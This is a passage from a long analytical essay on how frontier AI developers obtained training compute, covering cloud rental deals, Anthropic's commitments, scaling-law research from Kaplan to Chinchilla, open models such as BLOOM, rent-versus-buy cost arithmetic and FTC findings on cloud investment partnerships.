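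After its first agreement with Anthropic, SpaceX had about 1.1 million of its 1.4 million H100-equivalents left for its own laboratory in mid-2026. The GPUs for Google, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, would take a quarter of that remainder, not counting any new construction. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to grow to around 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027. A smaller developer, Reflection AI, is also renting there for $150 million a month.

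Meta has moved in the opposite direction, from owning its machines to also renting them. In 2025 it agreed to buy cloud computing from CoreWeave for $14.2 billion, from Google for $10 billion, from Nebius, another GPU rental company, for $3 billion, and reportedly from Oracle for $20 billion. Averaged over the contracts' terms, these deals come to $7–8 billion a year. At the $1.34 per H100-hour that Epoch AI assumes for such deals, that would pay for 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of what Meta had in operation at the end of 2025.

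Little of that capacity was available at first. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 show that only two customers each made up more than a tenth of its revenue. Meta was almost certainly not one of them, which would put its spending there at no more than about $800 million a year, a third of the eventual rate. Large cloud contracts often start this way, so the announcement date is a poor guide to when a developer can use the machines.

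### Bills and commitments in late 2026

Compute spending has grown quickly at both of the large renters:

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion planned | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone |

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending at a pace of close to $40 billion a year, near OpenAI's budget for 2026. The figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's is a plan for the whole year and Anthropic's is a rate from one quarter.

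About half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic told investors that this compute currently costs "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. The short-term spending, along with a charge for matching donations, was largely responsible for turning a second-quarter profit into the $567 million operating loss reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors notes that the $5.0 billion matches what SpaceX received from its unnamed customer, though neither company has linked the two.

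Anthropic still owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*), less than a tenth of its compute bill for the second quarter alone. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion in the revised prospectus, well above the $567 billion in Forlini's title, which comes from the first version. At least $276.2 billion of the revised total is for three cloud providers: $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the providers deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

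About $213.8 billion of the total is much less certain, because it is for arrangements that can still be cancelled or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding the money to build. Anthropic expected to pay $4.3 billion of that sum by the end of September 2027. Across all its commitments, it expected to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, or about 8% of the total. Adding up announced deals therefore overstates the machines a developer will have in the next year or two.

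Anthropic is also trying to depend less on the big clouds, through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the sites and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion. Forlini describes this as Anthropic setting up its own data centres, but it will be renting a dedicated cluster, without a large cloud company as an intermediary. This arrangement lets Anthropic secure buildings and power early and order the chips later, once it knows what it needs.

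The largest companies that own data centres, including those that rent to OpenAI and Anthropic, had capital spending of $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which projects $770 billion for the year. Only part of this will serve the leading AI developers.

Epoch AI has not yet published estimates of each developer's capacity at the end of 2026. In May, some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by then. Epoch AI thought another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing capacity was likely. Fourfold growth would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents, more than all five developers together had a year earlier.

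## What did open research contribute?

Until about 2022, the developers of the largest models could take much of the training data, software and network designs they needed from work that others had published, along with evidence that larger runs would produce better models. Universities produced some of this work, but companies such as Google, Nvidia and OpenAI published a great deal of it. Most leading companies have since become far more secretive, so open research explains the earlier growth in training compute better than the recent growth.

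### Data, software and designs

AlexNet's developers trained it on ImageNet, a dataset that university researchers had put together and shared. The developers then released their code for training such networks on graphics cards, so other groups didn't have to write their own.

Language models need large amounts of text, and much of it has come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Amazon hosts the archive on its cloud, so researchers can rent machines close to the data instead of downloading it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that filtered text from Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. The raw text was free, but OpenAI had to filter it, keeping only 570 gigabytes out of 45 terabytes.

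Google released its machine-learning software TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook (now Meta) followed with PyTorch. With either, a researcher writes only the forward pass and the software computes the backward pass. Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed later made it easier to spread one model over many chips. Both companies had a commercial reason to give this software away, since Nvidia sells AI chips and Microsoft rents them to customers.

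Designs also spread between competitors. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it for GPT-3 and GPT-4, which both set records for training compute. Papers on parallel training, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM papers, described how to train such models on thousands of chips.

### How a scaling law works

Better tools made large runs possible, but companies also needed a reason to pay for them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020 by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave them one. It measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, training data and training compute.

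Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 13.5% has a loss of 2, and a perfect prediction has a loss of zero.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They also varied the batch size, the length of the passages and the shape of the network. Shape hardly mattered. They could change the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss, as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. Scale mattered much more, and the results fitted three simple formulas:

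loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / parameters)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / tokens)^0.095

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / compute in petaflop/s-days)^0.050

Each formula applies when the other factors are not limiting the model's performance. All three are power laws, which means that each doubling of the input lowers the loss by the same percentage: about 5% for parameters, 6% for data and 3% for compute. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, so it is easy to extend.

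The small exponents also mean that reducing the loss takes much more compute. Halving it would take 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much.

### Larger models or more data?

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size may matter more than the amount of data. They found that the best number of parameters grows as compute^0.73 and the best number of tokens as compute^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data.

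OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, training a model with 175 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens. Other companies trained even larger models on about the same amount of data. DeepMind, for example, trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens.

DeepMind then reached a different conclusion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

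- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss was high for models that were too small or too large, with a minimum in between.
- They fitted one formula to all the results.

The first two methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.49, and the third gave 0.46. Parameters and data should therefore grow about equally, each about 3.2-fold for a tenfold increase in compute. With the fitted constants, the formula is:

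loss = 1.693 + 406.4 / parameters^0.339 + 410.7 / tokens^0.285

The first term is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third the loss from having too little data. Applied to three models, the formula shows what was wrong with the earlier approach:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
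|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

Gopher had 60% more parameters than GPT-3, but by this formula the extra parameters lowered the loss by only about 0.01. Limited data raised the loss of both models far more than limited size did.

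DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. Because it was smaller, it also needed less compute to run. This was only one direct test at large scale, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparable runs at intermediate sizes.

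Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though some later models went well above it. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for lowering it with every model, so shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen much and looked worse than they should have.

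This explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to reproduce the earlier result and then corrected one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to that of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
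| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and other settings for each model, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues had started from a raw exponent of 0.88, which they corrected to 0.73 to allow for their fixed batch size.)

The most important errors all distorted the results for small models. The compute count left out the last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for every possible token, and so missed about 90% of the compute in the smallest models but only 10% in the largest. Warm-up, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted so long that some small models had already trained on their optimal number of tokens before it ended. The fixed batch size was also too large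 for small models. These errors put small models at a disadvantage, so the best model size seemed to rise faster with compute than it really did.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis using a different method. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, left out the parameters in the lookup tables as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and looked only at small models. This gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. They put less weight on training settings than Porian and colleagues did, but both papers support the equal split.

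The newer paper had flaws too. Its third method gave an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, an implausibly narrow range for a few hundred runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Epoch AI partly reconstructed the data, refitted the formula and got an exponent of 0.51, in line with the other two methods.

Pearce and Song write that the disagreement led companies to use "vast amounts of compute" inefficiently. According to the formula, a better-proportioned model could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 41% of its compute using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, or 61% using Epoch AI's. The excess compute cost a lot of money on a single run, but it equals only four to seven months of growth when training compute grows fivefold a year.

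OpenAI and DeepMind had described their methods in enough detail for others to find these mistakes cheaply. Public research on the formulas continues. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both the 2020 and 2022 formulas to models with a single ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict the loss at other ratios. The 2020 formula explained 50% of the variation on average, and the 2022 formula explained 78%. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of both and has lower errors than the 2022 formula in most of the paper's tests.

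### From curves to budgets

Scaling laws gave companies grounds to fund larger training runs by making the results more predictable. A developer could train a series of small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the result of a larger run before paying for it.

GPT-3 was an early test of the power law between compute and loss. Brown and colleagues found that the law held for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. GPT-4 was a stricter test because OpenAI made its forecast in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the company predicted the model's final loss very accurately shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. That forecast was good for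 most of the problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest ones.

Such forecasts save considerable money. If a final run costs $100 million, a run with a thousandth of the compute costs $100,000 at the same price per unit of compute. A company can afford many of these smaller runs before it commits to the final one.

However, loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, and OpenAI later warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. Scaling laws also do not show whether customers will pay enough for a better model to cover the cost of training it, so that remained a business judgement.

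People in the industry credit scaling laws with encouraging investment. In *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Wolfe writes that they give developers "the necessary confidence to continue investing in scale". A presentation at Hot Chips (2024), a computer chip conference, moved directly from the predictable returns of scaling to "Implications for Infrastructure".

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI six months before Kaplan and colleagues published, so the published paper cannot have prompted the deal, although OpenAI may have had early results to show Microsoft. OpenAI would also have had its findings without publishing them. Publication mattered most outside OpenAI, where it gave competitors the same argument for larger budgets and gave DeepMind a result to test and correct.

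Kaplan and colleagues had also warned that their scaling laws would eventually fail. If data grew as slowly as they recommended, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. They expected this at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, which they thought was many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3 used about a third of that amount, and GPT-4 later used about 24 times as much. The equal split between model size and data largely removed the problem by giving large models more data, so it may have mattered more by allowing later growth than by saving compute on any one run.

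### Doing the same with less

Published research also reduced the compute needed for a given result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less than AlexNet had in 2012, so the required compute had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have produced an 11-fold gain over the same period.

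EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes over the data and half as much compute per pass. Hernandez and Brown attribute the progress to several published ideas, including batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and residual connections, which let information skip layers. They could measure the progress because most of the networks were available as open-source code, many as PyTorch's own examples.

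The exact factor depends on debatable choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Progress also varied by task. The compute needed for a given quality of machine translation fell 61-fold in three years.

These efficiency gains did not reduce total compute use. While the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy was falling, the compute used in the largest training runs rose about 300,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied that increase by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 and estimated that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times as much "effective" compute as in 2012.

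It is harder to show that the savings caused the larger runs. In Kaplan and colleagues' power law, a better algorithm lowers the loss just as extra compute does, but the next doubling of compute still lowers it by about 3%, the same as without the better algorithm. Efficiency therefore doesn't increase the benefit of a larger run as measured by loss, but it can increase the financial return if it makes models good enough to sell.

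Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether efficiency gains reduce compute use. DeepMind used all of Chinchilla's efficiency gain to train a better model rather than to cut training costs. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but its overall research spending kept rising. Developers seem to have reinvested most of what they saved. But cheaper chips and eager investors would also have encouraged larger runs, and the available figures cannot separate these causes.

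### Open models on shared machines

Some researchers tried to combine published methods with machines that someone else provided. EleutherAI, a group that began as an online community of volunteers, released GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the chips. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe a cluster of 96 Nvidia A100s, on which they trained 20 billion parameters for 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens:

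6 × 20 × 10^9 × 150,000 × 3.15 × 10^6 ≈ 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP

BLOOM came out a few months later. Hundreds of volunteers built it through the BigScience project on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) gives its size as 176 billion parameters and its training data as 366 billion tokens, so training it took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Its model card, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces, lists the French government among the model's funders.

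The table compares both with the frontier of their time, using the short formula for every model:

| Model | Release | Machines | Training compute, in FLOP | Share of PaLM's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | V100s in a Microsoft cluster | 3.2 × 10^23 | 12% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | early 2022 | 96 A100s from CoreWeave | 5.7 × 10^22 | 2% |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Google's TPUs | 2.5 × 10^24 | 100% |
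| BLOOM | July 2022 | 384 A100s in Jean Zay | 3.9 × 10^23 | 15% |

BLOOM, a public project, used slightly more compute than GPT-3, which had set the record two years earlier. Google had already trained PaLM with more than six times as much compute as BLOOM. GPT-4 followed eight months after BLOOM, with about 54 times as much.

Both projects relied heavily on published work. They based their software on Megatron-LM, and EleutherAI also used DeepSpeed. Black and colleagues lacked the resources to test different settings on a model of that size, so they took most of their settings from the GPT-3 paper and chose a learning rate between those of two OpenAI models.

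BLOOM also shows how much a project can lose when a relevant result is published after training has begun. The BLOOM team had planned to train on about 341 billion tokens, the size of its dataset. When Hoffmann and colleagues' paper appeared, the team added 25 billion tokens by repeating some of the data. BLOOM was still trained on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of the ratio the paper suggested.

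Companies also benefited from open projects. EleutherAI assembled the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. The developers of Jurassic-1, a commercial model nearly nine times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, told Black and colleagues that they had trained it on the Pile.

### What remains open?

Frontier developers share far less of their research today. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, collaborations between industry and academia produced five, and academia alone produced only one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without training code, whereas in 2020 about as many notable models had open-source training code as had none.

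The count probably understates academia's contribution, because papers take years to collect citations, while an expensive training run makes a model notable immediately. But this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and it is unrelated to the missing code.

GPT-4 illustrates the decline in openness. OpenAI cited published scaling laws to explain how it had forecast the model's performance, but withheld the model's size, data and training compute. Others could therefore learn much less from OpenAI's papers than it could still learn from theirs.

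The strongest evidence that openness still matters comes from companies that release their models' weights. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, along with a detailed account of how it trained the model. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek's papers also help university researchers. Porian and colleagues, for example, based their method for setting each model's learning rate and batch size on one of these papers. Alibaba, Z.ai and Nvidia also release weights, and unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025.

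Open research requires more than open weights. Anyone can run or adapt a model with open weights, but nobody can repeat its training run without the data and the training code. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes both of these for its OLMo models. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI credits careful selection of the training data alone, which is too simple because the "Think" models also go through reinforcement learning.

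These examples show that open work can produce good models with relatively little compute, but they are weaker evidence about the largest training runs. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a hundredth of the compute of Grok 3, which came out two months later. The largest budget in Porian and colleagues' experiments was about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, some 20 million times less than Grok 4's training compute. A method that works at that scale may fail at the frontier, and only a few companies can afford to test it there.

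Some knowledge about very large runs still becomes public. ByteDance has described how it keeps thousands of chips running, and Nvidia publishes its methods for parallel training and low-precision arithmetic. But the leading developers mostly do not publish their data, their reinforcement-learning methods or the results of their large experiments. It is therefore easier for a newcomer to learn how to operate a large cluster than how to decide what to train on it.

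## Would training runs have grown as fast without rented computing?

A newcomer can learn from published papers how to run a large cluster, but still has to buy or rent one. Renting avoids the huge purchase price, but how much it saves in the long run depends mainly on how steadily the developer will use the chips.

### Renting or buying 10,000 chips

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 H100s for a 90-day training run:

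10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the rent comes to about $43 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* prices a server with eight of Nvidia's H200s, which match the H100's speed but have more memory, at about $450,000. The developer would need to buy 1,250 servers, which would cost $563 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the network between servers makes up about 19% of a cluster's price, which brings the total to $694 million.

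Large buyers probably pay less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $440 million for this cluster. The building, cooling and other costs add $14 billion per gigawatt, or about $200 million here. Buying everything would therefore cost 15 to 21 times as much as the rent. (A developer can also put its own machines in someone else's building, which Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) describes as increasingly common.)

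But a buyer still has the chips after 90 days, so the fairer comparison is with the yearly cost of owning them. An earlier version of Epoch AI's cost model, based on H100s, put this at $10.8 million per megawatt, including electricity, staff, the building and the cost of the money tied up. With its share of the other equipment, an H100 needs 1,453 watts:

$10.8 million × 0.001453 / 8,760 hours ≈ $1.79 per chip-hour

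The 10,000 chips would cost their owner about $157 million a year, even if they stood idle for most of it. Dividing $1.79, the hourly cost of owning one chip, by a rental price gives the share of the year a developer must use the chips before owning becomes cheaper than renting. The October 2026 prices below come from IntuitionLabs, and the three-year price comes from a SemiAnalysis survey that Epoch AI cites.

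| Rental offer | Price per H100-hour | Price of 21.6 million chip-hours | Owning is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, no commitment, October 2026 | $6.88 | $149 million | 26% of the year |
| Amazon, prepaid block of time, October 2026 | $5.97 | $129 million | 30% |
| Lambda, a GPU rental company, October 2026 | $3.99 | $86 million | 45% |
| The example above | $2.00 | $43 million | 90% |
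| Three-year contract, August 2025 | $1.30 | $28 million | never |

A developer with one 90-day run a year uses its chips 25% of the time, so it should rent at any of these prices. A company that keeps its chips busy all year with training, experiments and customers' questions should usually buy, if it can raise the money.

The three-year price was below the cost of owning because H100s were no longer the newest chips. One-year rentals had cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and just over $2 in 2024. Companies that bought at the start bore that fall, while those that rented a year at a time could sign a cheaper contract or move to better chips. Renters also take a risk, because prices can rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen by 40% as demand for Anthropic's models and for open models grew. For the newer GB200, the same survey gave a three-year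 price of $3.30 an hour, against an ownership cost of about $2.03 in Epoch AI's current model. At those prices, owning is cheaper if the chips are in use for more than 61% of the year.

Owners also have to guess how long the hardware will stay useful. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year to own. That figure would rise to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and fall to about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

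Demand is just as hard to predict. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, explains in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) that small changes in monthly growth compound into a very wide range of outcomes within one or two years. A company that buys far too much capacity can go bankrupt. Short rentals pass much of that risk to the cloud provider, which can spread it over many customers.

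### What a long contract gives up

Short rentals are cheap because customers share the cost of the hardware. If four developers each need the example cluster for 90 days, one after another, a provider can serve them all with the same chips. The cluster costs the provider $157 million a year, or about $39 million per customer, so it makes a small profit by charging each customer $43 million.

A customer with a long exclusive contract has to cover the whole year's cost alone. If it used the chips only for 90 days of training, it would pay at least $7.27 for each chip-hour used, more than Amazon charges customers who make no commitment. Renting a dedicated cluster therefore makes sense only for a developer that can keep it busy, and such a developer could save money by owning one.

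In return for the extra cost, the provider raises the money, finds the site and power, and may be able to use the machines for someone else afterwards. OpenAI's bills give a rough idea of the premium. Its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, an average of about 1.1 gigawatts if it grew at a constant percentage rate. On that basis, a cloud bill of $16.3 billion is $14.5 million per megawatt, between a third and two-thirds more than the cost of owning in Epoch AI's two models. The true premium could be quite different, because the bill may cover more than chips and OpenAI may have added capacity unevenly.

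### What did a training run cost?

There are two main ways to estimate the cost of a training run. The simpler one multiplies the chip-hours by a rental price. The other estimates how much value the chips lost during the run and adds the cost of electricity. Cottier and colleagues used both, with 142 historical prices for 24 kinds of chip.

They assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come out. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) gives a similar figure, a 30% yearly fall in the cost of a given amount of performance. For a short run:

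hardware cost ≈ value at the start × 0.322 × length of the run in years

(The factor is 0.322 because value falls continuously at a rate of 32.2% a year, which adds up to a loss of about 28% over the year.) For the example cluster, worth $440–694 million, this gives $35–55 million, close to the $43 million in rent.

GPT-4 shows how far the purchase price can be from the cost of one run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying its hardware cost $800 million, but that the final run used up only $40 million of hardware and energy. If the chips had been on sale for two years, they would have been worth about 52% of their original price when training began. A 95-day run would then have cost:

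$800 million × 0.52 × 0.322 × 95/365 ≈ $35 million

Electricity would account for most of the remaining $5 million. The method assumes that the chips have other work before and after the run. For a developer with no other use for them, the cost would be much closer to the full $800 million.

Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average, because those prices also cover the provider's profit, its buildings and the time its machines stand idle. Big developers usually pay less than the public price, so Cottier and colleagues expect this method to overestimate their costs. The 2024 edition of the AI Index used rental prices to estimate training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. With the other method, the estimates are $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra.

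The choice of method reverses the order of the two models. Google does not pay itself a rental margin, and Cottier and colleagues valued its chips at far less than comparable Nvidia ones. They valued a TPU v4 at about $5,200, between its estimated manufacturing cost of $2,200 and the $12,100 price of an equivalent GPU. The lower estimate for Gemini Ultra is the better guide to what the model cost Google. The higher estimate is closer to what a company without its own machines would have paid, so it helps show how much Google gained from owning its chips.

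The methods agree much better on growth, because an error that doubles every estimate doesn't change the growth rate. For models among the ten largest at release, Cottier and colleagues found that costs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 when calculated from hardware and energy, and 2.5-fold when calculated from rental prices. Without the models trained on TPUs, whose costs are the least certain, the hardware figure rises to about 2.9-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found growth of about 3.2-fold a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5-fold. These estimates cover different models and periods, so they do not show that cost growth has sped up.

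None of these growth rates includes salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimate that pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, so cheap computing alone would not have made a laboratory competitive.

### The case for a large contribution

The argument that cloud companies made much of the growth possible depends on three claims:

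- Much of the growth in training compute came from using more chips per run.
- Young laboratories could not have bought that many chips.
- Nobody else would have supplied them.

The growth in chips per run is well established and accounts for about 41% of compute growth in Epoch AI's breakdown. Without it, longer runs and faster chips would have increased compute only about 2.2-fold a year. But the breakdown includes models that Google and Meta trained on their own machines, so renting could explain only part of the growth in chips per run.

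Most young laboratories could not have bought the computers they used. Buying GPT-4's hardware would have used four-fifths of the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and the Frontier Data Centers Hub puts it at $44 billion. At those prices, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would have cost $72–84 billion to build, more than four times its cloud bill for the year.

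The main exception is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. At the prices in the example, the computing hardware for its first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 would have cost $4.4–6.9 billion. So a young company could own a frontier cluster if it raised enough money, though even xAI rented its chips at first.

The least certain part of the argument is whether anyone else would have supplied the chips, and the answer has probably changed over time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs with money from investment funds and banks. The lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy the machines and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the machines.

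Other lenders provided about $15.2 billion for five data centres to house Anthropic's machines. Anthropic had announced the whole programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

However, lenders relied on other companies as well as Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the machine debt, up to a limit. Google gave similar support for the data centre rent. Only $4.5 billion of the machine debt had no such backing. Its interest rate is 8.5%, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part, partly because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

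This is good evidence that Anthropic could raise money outside the usual cloud contracts in 2026, but weak evidence that OpenAI could have done so in 2019, when lenders had no large AI business to judge. Even in 2026, The Information called capital the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. The arrangement is also still a form of renting. It shows that a developer may be able to rent machines from someone other than a cloud company, but not that it can manage without renting.

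### Investment that returns as rent

Cloud companies also gave their customers money. The most detailed official account is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), in which staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined three partnerships using internal documents from all five companies. The totals below come from public reports and run to January 2025:

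| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion |

(Amazon's figure leaves out any commitment that came with the second half of its investment.)

The FTC's staff call this "circular spending", because much of the investment returns to the investor as payment for computing. The provider also risks less than the headline amount. Suppose it invests $4 billion, the developer spends all of it on the provider's cloud, and each dollar of service costs the provider 60 cents. The provider then has shares that it bought for $4 billion, at a net cost of $2.4 billion. (The 60 cents is invented for illustration.)

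The FTC's staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw investments and cloud contracts as linked, although at least one of the three providers had told the press that it decided on them separately. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing or use it internally, and would at least recover what it had spent on the machines.

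If a customer can't pay for the thousands of AI chips installed for it, a cloud company can rent them to its other customers, while a bank that repossessed them would have to find a buyer. Being able to reuse the chips lowers the cloud company's risk even under an exclusive contract, which makes it more willing to build for a customer with little revenue. This is a strong reason to think other suppliers would have been slower to serve OpenAI and Anthropic.

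The developers also got discounts, some much larger than those providers advertised. Google, for instance, advertised about 56% off certain GPU machines for a three-year commitment. The FTC did not study what other large customers negotiated privately, so it is unclear how much of the discounts came from the partnerships.

The same terms could shut out other developers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for years, and during the shortage of 2023 some AI developers waited months for servers. The FTC's staff warned that a provider with a stake in one developer might limit what it supplies to that developer's competitors. The staff did not report that this had happened or try to assess the effect on competition. But cloud companies clearly had considerable influence over which young laboratories could train large models.

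Some cloud companies also design AI chips. Google would probably have developed its TPUs even without customers to rent them to, since it used them in its own data centres for more than two years before renting any out. Epoch AI, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per chip-hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed.

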